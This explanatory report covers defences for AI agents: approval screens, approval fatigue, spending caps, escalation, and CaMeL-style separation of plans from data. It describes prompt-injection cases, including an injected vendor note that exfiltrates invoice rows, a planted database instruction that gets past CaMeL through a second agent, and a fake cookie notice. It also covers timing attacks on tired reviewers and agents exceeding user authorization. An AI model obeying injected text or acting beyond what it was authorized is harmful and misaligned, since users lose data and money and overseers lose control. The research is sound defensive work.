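The customer types the payment into her computer, which passes it to the device. The device displays the payment and the code. If the payment is the one she typed, she copies the code into the computer, which sends both to the bank. The bank computes the code for the payment it received and pays only if the two codes match.

Malicious software on the computer might send the device the details of a different payment, such as $4,000 to a thief. The device would then display the thief's account, and the customer would not copy the code. If the software instead sent the true details to the device and the false ones to the bank, the code would not match the payment the bank received. The software can still block the payment to the plumber, but it can't make the bank accept a payment the customer did not approve.

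Basin and colleagues confirmed this with Tamarin, the protocol-checking program. Their definition of authenticity requires that the customer communicated the message at some point, but it doesn't require that the bank act on it only once. A real bank would therefore need to include a payment number in m. Otherwise the software could save the message and its code and send them again next month.

The protocol works the same way with an agent in the middle, but the agent's user may know less about the payment than the customer in the example, who knows what she wants to pay and to whom. If the user said only "pay whatever I owe the plumber", she has nothing to compare the account number with. The device can guarantee that the bank receives the payment she approved, but she needs some other way to find out whether the account is the plumber's.

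### What you see is what you sign

Engineers who work on digital signatures call the general requirement "what you see is what you sign". Josang and Alfayyadh point out in *Robust WYSIWYS* that a signature's security depends on the integrity of the computer that produces it as well as on the cryptography. Someone who signs a contract on a compromised computer may put a valid signature on a different contract.

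Taken literally, the requirement is impossible to meet. Lioy, Ramunno and colleagues, in *Motivations for a theoretical approach to WYSIWYS*, observe that people sign a string of bits, which they never see. They see one possible representation of it, and the recipient may see another. Lioy and colleagues therefore propose the condition

F_S(doc) ≡ F_V(doc)

Here doc is the string of bits, F_S is the process that turns it into what the signer sees, and F_V is the process that turns it into what a later reader sees. The sign ≡ means that the two versions have the same meaning, even if they look different. For example, a faxed order is still good if the print is rough but complete and unambiguous.

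Kiljan, Vranken and van Eekelen, in *User-friendly Manual Transfer of Authenticated Online Banking Transaction Data*, describe how banks apply the idea:

1. The customer enters a payment on her computer.
2. The computer sends it to the bank.
3. The bank sends the main details and a one-time password to a trusted device over a secure channel.
4. The customer compares the details with what she entered. If they match, she types the password into the computer, which sends it to the bank.

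European payment law has a similar rule. *Security Measures for the Application of Strong Customer Authentication*, a chapter of a European Commission regulation, requires that the payer know the amount and the payee, and that the authentication code be specific to both, so a code for paying $400 to a plumber can't be used to pay anyone else.

These schemes still depend on the customer to make the comparison, which people do badly. AlZomai, Alfayyadh and colleagues, in *An Experimental Investigation of the Usability of Transaction Authorization*, studied authorization over a second channel, using a simulated bank that sent codes by text message. Each text also gave the destination account, and in the simulated attacks it accurately showed the attacker's account number instead of the one the participant had intended. When five or more digits were different, the attack succeeded 21% of the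 time, according to Finextra's *SMS banking passwords fail to stop hackers*. When only one digit was different, it succeeded 61% of the time.

Kiljan and colleagues suggest removing the comparison. The customer first types the payment into the trusted device, which produces a single code containing both the payment and the proof that it is hers. She then copies the code into the computer. If she mistypes it, the bank rejects it and she tries again. The code is longer than an ordinary one-time password, so it takes more effort to copy. The method would also protect a payment that an agent sends, but the user would need to know the amount and the account already and type them in herself, which is a good part of the agent's job.

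### Consent Integrity

A coding agent's actions are much harder to display than a payment. Weng (2026), in *What You Approve Is What Executes*, adapts the banking idea to agents that run commands on a user's computer, and calls the resulting property Consent Integrity. It relies on a mediator, a program between the agent and the rest of the computer that the agent does not control. Consent Integrity has four conditions:

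- **Truthful rendering.** The mediator describes the action by examining the action itself, and never relies on the agent's account of it.
- **Faithfulness.** The description includes everything that matters for security, such as sending data over the network, reading passwords or deleting files for good, even when the command disguises it.
- **Trusted path.** The agent cannot draw on the approval screen, cover it or answer it.
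- **Binding to execution.** An approval covers one exact action, and no other action can run under it.

No program can meet the faithfulness condition for every command, because a short command may start a long script or a program that is hard to inspect. Weng therefore proposes a weaker version, in which the mediator marks a command "uninspectable" and asks the user if it cannot work out what the command does, instead of presenting it as safe.

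Weng built a prototype of about 500 lines that analyses commands, describes them and binds each approval to one action. Weng assumed the trusted path instead of building it, and also assumed that the agent can act only through the mediator. Truthful rendering and binding to execution both depend on that second assumption. The prototype therefore tests only the descriptions, not a complete defence, and Weng did not try it on a commercial agent.

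Weng ran it on two public collections that other people had compiled. One documents ways to abuse ordinary programs, and the other gives examples of normal use.

| What the mediator did | 1,330 abuses | 28,798 ordinary commands |
|---|---|---|
| Passed the command silently | 10.0% | 4.1% |
| Asked the user, with a specific warning | 30.5% | 8.9% |
| Asked the user, marking the command uninspectable | 59.5% | 87.0% |

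The specific warnings are useful because they appeared more than three times as often for abuses as for ordinary commands. The "uninspectable" label appeared more often for ordinary commands than for abuses, so a user who sees it learns almost nothing about whether the command is dangerous and would soon get used to approving commands that carry it.

The mediator also passed a larger share of the abuses than of the ordinary commands, because it lets programs on its trusted list do some things without a prompt. All the abuses that passed silently used programs on that list, while most of the 6,503 tools in the collection of ordinary commands are too obscure to be on it. A programmer who runs the same few common commands all day would probably get fewer prompts than the table suggests.

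Lengthening Weng's list would reduce prompts but let more abuses pass, and shortening it would have the opposite effect. Better analysis helps somewhat, and extra checks had already reduced the silent passes from 15.0% to 10.0%. But Weng measured that improvement on the same collection, so new abuses might get past the prototype more often.

### Approval fatigue

Frequent prompts cause approval fatigue, in which people stop paying attention to what they approve. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* (March 2026) reported that users of Claude Code, its coding agent, accepted 93% of permission prompts. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (August 2026) reported 97%.

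Most commands are safe, so a high approval rate does not prove that people are careless. Anthropic points out that users rejected 39% of the plans Claude presented for approval, but they may have understood those plans and preferred another approach.

An experiment in the August article is better evidence. Anthropic hired 1,053 professional testers through a research company for a coding study, without telling them which behaviour it was measuring. At one point in each session, a prompt displayed a clearly dangerous command in place of the real one. Only 13.6% of the testers refused it. The refusal rate was about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts. A check that catches 13.6% of harmful requests would reduce an attacker's success rate from 20% to about 17%.

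The testers worked in a test environment with none of their own files at risk, so they may have been less careful than usual. Anthropic also had a commercial reason to publish the result, because it was replacing most of these prompts with an automatic classifier. The classifier blocked 89% of the same commands, but in March Anthropic reported that it missed 17% of 52 real cases in which Claude had gone beyond what the user authorized. The classifier reads the user's messages and the agent's commands but not the agent's explanations, so the agent can't use them to get a command approved. This is close to Weng's truthful rendering, except that a model reads the result instead of a person.

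People are much better at catching dangerous commands when they expect them. *Humans missed 1 in 3 threats approving AI agent commands* (Wauters, 2026) analysed about 409,000 decisions from an online game in which players approve or deny an agent's commands under time pressure. Players missed about a third of threats overall, but only 11.7% of the obviously destructive commands. About 34% of the commands were threats, and players knew to look for them. The players and commands differed from those in Anthropic's study, but the gap between the two results is large enough to suggest that many people can recognise a dangerous command and still approve it when they have stopped looking.

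Approval fatigue resembles push bombing, except that an attacker who has deceived an agent does not need to send extra prompts. The agent's normal work produces plenty, and the attacker needs only one harmful request among them. An approval screen could ask the user to type the payment amount or the recipient's name, much as NIST has users copy login codes. This would prevent reflexive clicks, but users would hardly tolerate it a hundred times a day.

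Many users turn off approval prompts. Anthropic found that a quarter of interactive Claude Code sessions start in a mode that skips them. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examined 290 reports of agents damaging files and found that problems with user review contributed to 105. In 80 reports, the user had set the agent to proceed without asking. In 31, the prompt gave too little information for an informed decision. For instance, a request to run "python3 setup.py" looks routine, but approving it authorizes whatever the script contains.

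Developers have given users few good options. According to *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* (2026), most prompts in real products show a raw command on a single line. *How Agents Ask for Permission* (Michael and Roesner, 2026) found that the only alternative to frequent prompts is often a model that reviews actions automatically, with little or no control for the user.

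*Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), a study of people who work in software, warns that users may approve requests repeatedly out of habit, fatigue or pressure to finish the work. If a developer treated these approvals as a sign that the user no longer wanted to be asked, the agent would ask less often just as its user stopped paying attention.

### Accurate descriptions that people still approve

Even without fatigue, a user can read an accurate description carefully and still miss what it means. *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a user who tells an agent to send an auditor only the summary totals of some invoices. A note from a vendor contains injected instructions, and the agent copies the full invoice rows into a file called report.csv. It then asks for permission to send report.csv to the auditor. The request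 gives the correct file name, recipient and action, but the file contains the rows the user said not to send.

A mediator that examined only this last step would describe it accurately but miss the problem. Hossain and colleagues built a monitor that tracks which files the agent made from which others. They then compared four approval screens in an experiment with 80 volunteers, 20 per screen. Each volunteer judged 12 requests, half of which broke the user's instructions.

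| What the screen displayed | Forbidden requests approved | Permitted requests approved | Median time per decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| A short description | 55.0% | 91.7% | 16.3 seconds |
| The exact details of the action | 43.3% | 90.0% | 23.4 seconds |
| The details, the user's instructions and a log of earlier steps | 32.5% | 87.5% | 38.6 seconds |
| The same facts, organised around the consequence | 24.2% | 85.8% | 33.2 seconds |

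The last screen quotes the user's original instructions and explains in two sentences that the attachment came from raw invoice rows and that the agent is about to send it to the auditor. It doesn't indicate whether this is forbidden, so the user still has to decide.

Giving people more information seems to have helped, but the benefit of organising it is less certain. After adjusting for other factors, Hossain and colleagues estimate that the last screen reduced unsafe approvals by 7.9 percentage points compared with the log, but the plausible range runs from a reduction of 19.7 points to an increase of 3.8. For violations that depended on several intermediate steps, people made seven unsafe approvals out of 30 with each screen. Two sentences may not be enough to explain how one file led to another and then to a third.

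The volunteers also saw far more forbidden requests than a real user would. Anthropic's results suggest that the figures would be worse in ordinary use, after weeks of harmless requests. A summary of consequences also creates a new risk, since people may trust it even when the monitor is wrong. Hossain and colleagues want the screen to link each statement to the recorded events and show any gap in the record, but they have not tested whether people would notice a wrong summary.

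Users sometimes approve an action they understand even though it goes beyond what they asked for. In *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (Yan, 2026), 113 people from outside the software industry supervised a simulated agent through a day of email and travel. Seven of the agent's 18 actions went beyond the assigned tasks. The screen described every action in plain language, including any recipient or amount.

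People who had to approve every action allowed 40.3% of those seven actions. Most of them let the agent call the airport to confirm a flight, which a real traveller might welcome. But 35.3% let it read private messages, and the same share let it permanently delete an old work timesheet. They spent about two and a half minutes making decisions in the whole session, so fatigue is unlikely to explain much of this. A helpful-sounding reason may be enough to get an action approved, and an attacker with a good pretext would supply one.

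Another group first wrote rules for spending, sending, deleting and reading private information, choosing "allow", "ask" or "never" for each. They chose "ask" for 114 of 140 rules, which postponed the decision. When the agent asked about actions beyond its tasks, they approved 66.8% of them. Perhaps they felt their rules had already dealt with the risk. Yan recruited some of this group later than the others, so the comparison is not fully randomized, but writing rules did not appear to make people more cautious.

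Software can take over some of these decisions. When Hossain and colleagues used their monitor to block actions instead of describing them, successful attacks on one agent fell from 52 of 120 to six. The agent completed slightly fewer honest tasks, 100 instead of 104. The monitor needed a complete record of the agent's actions and a clear statement of what the user had forbidden, which real systems often lack. When part of the record was missing, blocking every uncertain case reduced the share of honest tasks completed to 76.7%. Hossain and colleagues suggest sending those cases to a person, with an explanation of what is missing.

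At 33 seconds each, a hundred careful approvals would take a user 55 minutes, and Anthropic says its prompts require programmers to make dozens or hundreds of decisions a day. Few people will spend an hour a day supervising an assistant that is supposed to save them time, so a good approval screen is practical only if software settles most requests before they reach the user.

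## Limits, escalation rules and second approvers

Software can settle many requests by enforcing limits set in advance. OpenAI compared an agent to a customer service worker with a cap on refunds. It recommends that developers ask what controls would apply to a person in the agent's position, and apply the same ones to the agent.

OpenAI uses source-sink analysis, a method from software security, to work out where controls belong. A source is a way for an attacker to influence the system, such as an email the agent reads. A sink is a capability that becomes dangerous in the wrong context, such as sending information to a third party. An attacker needs both. An agent that reads strangers' emails but can only show its user a summary has hardly any sinks, and one that pays bills but reads only what its user types has no source that an outsider can reach. Most useful agents have both sources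 and sinks, so the designer has to keep them apart inside the system or put a check between them.

OpenAI built such a check, called Safe Url, to detect when ChatGPT would send a third party something it learned in a conversation. ChatGPT then either shows the user the information and asks her to confirm, or blocks the transfer and tells the agent to try another way. The restructuring email attack depended on such a transfer, because the attacker gained nothing until the agent submitted the employee's details.

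### Access and spending limits

Least privilege means giving a worker only the access the job requires. A cashier, for example, can open the till but not the safe. For an agent, it means narrow credentials and a short list of tools. *Formal Policy Enforcement for Agentic Systems* (2026) includes a test of short tool lists on AgentDojo, a benchmark of prompt injections in office, banking and travel tasks. Based on the user's request, a model chose the necessary tools, and software disabled the rest. The success rate of attacks on a GPT-4o agent fell from 14.1% to 3.1%, but the share of ordinary tasks the agent completed also fell, from 83.7% to 73.4%. A short list helps less when the user's task is to pay a bill, because the agent then needs the same payment tool that a thief would want it to use.

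Companies therefore also cap what an employee can spend, and the details of the cap matter. Suppose a fraudster poses as a user's sister and asks the user's agent for five payments in one day, starting small. The numbers are invented.

| Payment requested | Total requested so far | With a cap of 500 per payment | With a daily cap of 1,000 as well |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 50 | Paid | Paid |
| 200 | 250 | Paid | Paid |
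| 400 | 650 | Paid | Paid |
| 450 | 1,100 | Paid | Blocked |
| 480 | 1,580 | Paid | Blocked |
| **Loss** | | **1,580** | **650** |

The agents in He and colleagues' fraud simulations tended to judge each request separately, and a cap on single payments has the same weakness. The daily cap works because software tracks the total. The thief can still ask for the remaining 350 that day and another 1,000 the next. Over 30 days he could take 30,000, so the company also needs a weekly or monthly cap.

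*AESP* (2026), a proposed payment system for agents, has all of these limits. Its totals are rolling, so a thief cannot take one day's allowance just before midnight and the next day's just after. They also include money already reserved for payments in progress, which prevents simultaneous requests from each spending the same allowance. Only a person can loosen the limits, because an attacker could otherwise persuade the agent to raise its own cap.

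A budget does not always limit total spending. In *AIP* (2026), a protocol that lets one agent delegate a task to another, the budget in a token caps what that token authorizes. The software that checks the token does not add up what the agent has spent; the protocol leaves that to the system running the agents. A developer who overlooked this would have the 1,580 loss in the table while believing a budget was in force.

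The best evidence on payment limits comes from a contest in which people competed for $6,500 in prizes by attacking an agent in a simulated bank. In *APort Vault*, Uchibeke (2026) replayed their 4,371 attacks against 14 models, with and without a deterministic check on each transfer. Where the rules allowed payments only to listed recipients, the models made 140 forbidden transfers in 76,842 runs without the check. With it, they made none in 69,297 runs, and 25,370 payments still went through. Uchibeke's company makes the check, but comparing each recipient with a list should produce this result if the software works.

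The same experiment also shows a limit of such a rule: it can confirm that a recipient is on the approved list, but not that the recipient is owed money. In one setting with a single approved recipient, the models tried to make a payment in 79.4% of runs, and nearly all of those attempts succeeded.

### Delays, notices and a second person

A company might wait two days before its first payment to any new account. A clerk under pressure may waive the wait, but software can hold an agent's payment for the full two days however urgent the request sounds. The delay is useless if nobody reviews the payment in the meantime, so the system should also notify the holder of the paying account through a channel the agent can't alter and let them cancel the payment.

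Clorox's reset procedure sent confirmation emails after the reset. If the system instead sends the notice at the start of a waiting period, the owner can prevent the loss. OpenAI similarly holds that potentially dangerous actions should not happen silently. Notices, like callbacks, are better reserved for changes, such as a new payee, a higher limit or a different contact number. Delays also hurt honest people in real emergencies, so somebody has to be able to make exceptions without granting them to attackers.

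Companies require two people to approve riskier actions. myctrl.tools' *AC-3(2) Dual Authorization* reproduces a NIST security control that requires two authorized people to approve an action before it goes ahead. NIST suggests rotating the approvers to make collusion harder, and considering the danger of delay where safety requires an immediate response. The reason for such rules, according to the Missouri Office of Administration's *CC Separation of Duties*, is that two people are much less likely to collude than one is to misbehave alone.

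This reasoning is about dishonest employees. A social engineer doesn't need the approvers to collude, because one forged invoice may convince them both. Two approvers help most against deception if they look at different evidence. For example, one could check that the company ordered the goods while the other calls the supplier to confirm the bank account.

*Provable Authority* (2026) gives an example of requirements that rise with risk. A company's agent pays a routine $3,800 invoice from an established vendor without asking anyone. When the agent proposes paying $50,000 to a new vendor, the company needs evidence of who the payee is and where the money will go, and the manager who delegated the agent's authority must approve that exact request. Because the sum exceeds $25,000, a second person must approve it too. Their approval covers only this payment.

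### Keeping untrusted text from choosing actions

Caps limit the damage from a deceived agent. Some designs go further and stop a stranger's text from deciding what the agent does. Beurer-Kellner, Buesser and colleagues (2025), in *Design Patterns for Securing LLM Agents against Prompt Injections*, start from the principle that once an agent has read untrusted input, it must be impossible for that input to trigger a consequential action. They describe six designs:

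| Design | How it works | What an attacker's text can still do |
|---|---|---|
| Action selector | The model picks from a fixed list of actions and never reads the results | Lead to the wrong choice from the list, if the text is in the request itself |
| Plan, then execute | The model fixes its list of actions before it reads any outside material | Change the content of an action, such as the body of an email |
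| Map-reduce | A separate model reads each document and returns something very simple, such as yes or no | Get its own document misclassified |
| Dual LLM | One model has tools but never reads untrusted text, and another reads the text but has no tools | Corrupt a value that the first model passes along unseen |
| Code, then execute | The model writes a program that calls the tools and the reading model | Corrupt the values in the program |
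| Context minimization | The system deletes the user's prompt after turning it into a query | Affect the query, but not the wording of the answer |

Beurer-Kellner and colleagues' example of an action selector is a customer service chatbot that can only take actions such as retrieving a customer's last order or referring her to the page for changing her password. An assistant limited to such actions could not have sent a reset link to a stranger's email address. It also couldn't help a customer whose problem the designers had not anticipated.

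CaMeL, which Debenedetti and colleagues published in 2025, is the best-known design of the "code, then execute" type. *CaMeLoT* (2026), a later extension, describes how it works. Suppose a user asks her assistant to email today's schedule to her boss:

1. A planning model, which sees only her request, writes a short program to read the calendar, format the entries and email them to the boss.
2. An interpreter, which is ordinary software, runs the program and calls the tools.
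3. A second model, which has no tools, formats the calendar entries.
4. The interpreter labels each value with where it came from and who may read it.
5. Before each tool call, the interpreter checks the labels against the security policies.

If a calendar invitation contains a hidden instruction to forward the user's emails to an attacker, the program won't forward them, because it has no step for doing so. The hidden text could still distort the schedule that the boss receives.

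Suppose instead that the user asks the agent to pay an invoice, and the program takes the account number from a thief's email. The interpreter would label the number as coming from the email, and a policy could block payments to any account that is not in the company's records. Without that policy, the agent would pay the thief while still following its plan.

CaMeL's separation of plans from data can also fail when several agents work together. In *Can CaMeLs Talk?*, Peters-Gill, Semler and colleagues (2026) asked a coordinating agent to message a colleague on Slack with a summary of job applicants. One agent read the database, where the researchers had planted an instruction to email the data to an outside address, and another sent the messages. All three agents used CaMeL. The coordinator and the database agent kept to their plans, but the coordinator included the summary in its request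 to the messaging agent. That agent's planner treated the whole request as trusted and added a step that emailed the applicants' details to the outside address.

Their remedy, multi-CaMeL, sends instructions and data between agents separately, and the interpreter keeps anything derived from a tool's output out of the instructions.

### How much security, and at what cost

Peters-Gill and colleagues tested five models with 949 attacks each and measured usefulness on 112 industrial maintenance tasks from another benchmark. They configured no security policies, so the results show the effect of separating plans from data.

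| Model | Attacks that succeeded without CaMeL | With CaMeL on each agent | Tasks completed without CaMeL | With CaMeL on each agent | With multi-CaMeL |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5 | 1.5% | 0.0% | 88.4% | 67.0% | 67.9% |
| GPT-5.5 | 0.0% | 0.0% | 87.5% | 82.1% | 79.5% |
| GPT-4.1 | 36.1% | 0.5% | 81.2% | 64.3% | 48.2% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 24.6% | 0.4% | 75.9% | 55.4% | 50.9% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite | 2.1% | 0.0% | 64.3% | 20.5% | 26.8% |

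The attackers' average success rate fell from 12.9% to 0.2% with CaMeL and to zero with multi-CaMeL. But the two strongest models resisted nearly all these attacks without CaMeL, so for them the table shows the design's drawbacks more clearly than its benefit. The attacks were fixed, and Peters-Gill and colleagues warn that GPT-5.5's perfect score may not hold against an attacker who adapts.

Most of the tasks failed because the planner has to commit to a program before it sees any data. A person who finds a file missing can look somewhere else, but a CaMeL agent can do so only if its program already allows for that. Better planners anticipate more, which probably explains why GPT-5.5 lost only about five points. But Fable 5 lost 21, so capability is not the whole explanation.

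*Formal Policy Enforcement for Agentic Systems* also reports a trade-off between security and task completion. A strict rule that prohibited consequential actions after the agent had read untrusted text cut the attack success rate from 14.1% to 0.6%, but it also cut the share of ordinary tasks the agent completed from 83.7% to 33.2%. Under a finer rule, which checked whether the user had requested the action and where details such as the recipient came from, 0.9% of attacks succeeded and the agent completed 62.5% of tasks.

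A partial version of CaMeL may do very little to stop attacks. *INFUSE* (2026) tested a simplified gate based on CaMeL's main principle and found that attacks succeeded about as often with the gate as without it. In *Kernel-Layer Runtime Defense for LLM Agents Against Indirect Prompt Injection* (2026), CaMeL itself stopped attacks nearly as well as the paper's own system, which did best in the comparison, but it was considerably less useful.

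Agents that operate a computer by looking at the screen lose the most capability under this protection, because they normally decide each click after seeing the result of the last one. In *CaMeLs Can Use Computers Too*, Foerster, Blanchard and colleagues (2026) had the planner write a long program in advance, with branches for whatever might appear. On 109 tasks that Claude Sonnet 4.5 had completed without protection, the protected agent completed 28% on the first attempt and 57% in at least one of five attempts.

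An attacker can also exploit the branches in an agent's plan. Foerster and colleagues put a fake cookie notice inside an advertisement. The agent's program already included a step for dismissing cookie notices, so the agent clicked on the advertisement and went to the attacker's website without departing from its plan. The researchers tried two extra defences, and neither reliably stopped such attacks.

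### Escalation as a step in the protocol

If a limit blocks a request that may be honest, somebody has to decide what to do with it. Schneier on Security suggests that a drive-through agent should handle food orders and escalate everything else to a manager. Such an agent would be fast and secure but not very smart, and the essay argues that developers can have only two of those three qualities. To turn this suggestion into a procedure, a designer has to settle what triggers an escalation, who receives it, what evidence goes with it, and what happens if nobody answers.

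**The trigger** for escalation should be a rule in ordinary software, as with callbacks, not the agent's own suspicion. *A Two-Dimensional Framework for AI Agent Design Patterns* (2026) describes a gate that first blocks actions on a forbidden list, then allows those on a low-risk list, and sends the rest to a person. *Law at the Speed of AI* (2026) proposes a legal and technical framework in which software outside the agent issues every escalation, so the agent can't create, suppress or avoid one.

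Some products already have several levels of control. According to *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026), OpenAI's Operator asks users to confirm actions with real consequences, requires them to watch while it works on sensitive sites such as email, and declines some high-risk tasks. Amazon's Bedrock Agents can also hand an action back to a person to change its details or add missing information, which is often more useful than only letting them approve or reject it.

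The person who receives an escalated request should be authorized to decide and able to get information the agent lacks. For a change of bank account, this might be the employee who maintains the supplier records. The requester must have no say in choosing this person. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (2026) adds that the reviewer should not benefit from approving the agent's work, which would rule out a salesperson whose bonus depends on the deal.

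The evidence should include the original message, the exact action, earlier payments to the same person, and the result of each check, including checks that got no answer. Whoever reviews it can then see when a claim is supported only by an email from an unfamiliar address.

If nobody answers, the action should stay on hold and eventually expire, as with an unanswered callback. A backup recipient reduces the harm to honest requesters, but passing the request to whoever is available would let an attacker wait for a holiday when a lenient approver is covering.

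### How escalation can fail

The person who receives escalations becomes the next target. An attacker who learns that a finance manager approves large payments can call her first and mention that the agent will soon send her a routine request. The request then comes from the company's own system and matches what she was told, so she may trust it more than she would have trusted an email from the attacker.

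An agent's summaries, like its approval requests, can pass on the deception. The Singapore Consensus cites work in which Google DeepMind anticipates attacks designed to produce harmless-looking summaries for reviewers who trust automation. This risk is the main reason to send the original message with any summary.

A company may use a second AI agent as the approver to save money, but that agent may also be too lenient. In an Anthropic experiment, an AI shopkeeper called Claudius had been giving away too much, so Anthropic added an AI chief executive, Seymour Cash, to approve financial decisions. Discounts fell by about 80%, and Seymour Cash denied more than a hundred requests for lenient treatment of customers. But The Decoder's *Anthropic's AI store makes money while debating eternal transcendence* reports that Seymour Cash approved such requests eight times as often as it denied them.

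Two copies of one model are a poor substitute for two independent approvers, because a story that deceives the first will often deceive the second. Suppose each approver believes 20% of false stories. Two independent approvers would both believe 0.20 × 0.20 = 4% of them. If the second approver believes 80% of the stories that fool the first, both would believe 0.20 × 0.80 = 16%, only slightly less than the 20% that fool a single approver.

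Measurements suggest that this problem is serious even with different models. *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (2026) had a panel of nine AI judges label about 1,000 items. All nine were wrong on 51 of them, where independent errors would have produced fewer than one such case. The number of independent judges that a panel is worth is roughly

n = k / (1 + (k − 1)ρ)

where k is the number of judges and ρ is the average correlation between their errors. With k = 9 and ρ = 0.391, n is about 2.2.

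Using a different model as the second reviewer helps somewhat. In *When Does a Second Model Help?* (2026), two reviews by the same model shared 52.2% of their findings, compared with 37–46% for reviews by different models. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found that AI judges tend to accept wrong answers they would have given themselves, particularly from models made by the same company. A second agent with different evidence, such as access to the supplier records, would probably help more than one that only runs on a different model.

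Too many escalations wear people down, and an attacker can cause them deliberately. Turan (2026), in *Oversight Has a Capacity*, simulated a reviewer who is perfectly reliable for the first C requests and then gets gradually worse. The chance that the reviewer catches a dangerous request after ℓ requests is

r(ℓ) = max(0.2, 1 − 0.02 × max(0, ℓ − C))

Suppose C is 25 and an attacker hides one malicious action among 50 harmless ones. If the system escalates 88% of harmless actions, 44 of them reach the reviewer first. The malicious request is the 45th, and the reviewer misses it with probability 0.02 × (45 − 25) = 40%. If the system escalates only 26% of harmless actions, the reviewer has seen 13 when the malicious request arrives, and catches it. The attacker then needs about 100 harmless actions before the reviewer starts to tire.

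In the same simulation, escalating every action let 57% of dangerous actions through, while escalating 64% of actions let 42% of dangerous ones through. These results follow from the fatigue curve, which Turan assumed rather than measured. Real reviewers also make mistakes when fresh, as Anthropic's testers did with dangerous commands. The simulation is still a good reason not to assume that more escalation is always safer.

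*Law at the Speed of AI* proposes that a flood of escalations should trigger either tighter limits on what the agent may do or a requirement for a second approver. Tighter limits seem better, since a second approver would face the same flood. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* suggests rotating reviewers and planting known errors to test whether the reviewers are still paying attention.

### Do limits leave the agent useful?

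People use agents to avoid making every decision themselves, so tight limits can remove much of an agent's value. In one test in *APEX* (2026), spending limits cut spending by 27.3%, but only 52.8% of requests succeeded, because the software blocked anything that would have exceeded the budget. An agent that stops halfway through booking a trip may leave its user with a flight but no hotel.

Limits do not always make an agent less useful, however. *Formal Policy Enforcement for Agentic Systems* also turned an airline's written rules on matters such as cancellations and baggage into software checks. The average success rate of three customer service agents rose from 74.7% to 81.5%, probably because an agent could correct itself after trying something against the rules. GPT-5.2 improved by 14.5 points, but Gemini 3.1 Pro got slightly worse. These checks enforced rules that were already part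 of the job, whereas CaMeL restricts how an agent may work.

For other tasks, the limits can depend on how easily an action can be undone and how much harm it could do, which is how *A Two-Dimensional Framework for AI Agent Design Patterns* recommends sorting actions. An agent could draft emails and make refundable bookings freely and pay familiar suppliers up to a cap, but paying a new account would require a callback and a second person. According to the Singapore Consensus, Microsoft has similarly argued that only uncertain or higher-impact actions should go to human reviewers.

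Categories that are too coarse block safe actions, and ones that are too fine are hard to keep up to date. Some actions are also less reversible than they look. An agent can restore a deleted file from a backup, but not if an attacker has persuaded it to delete the backup first. Nobody can take back a customer list once a stranger has read it, so a limit on disclosure has to apply before the agent sends anything. Payments are easier, because a waiting period gives people a day or two to cancel a transfer that would be irrevocable once it went through.
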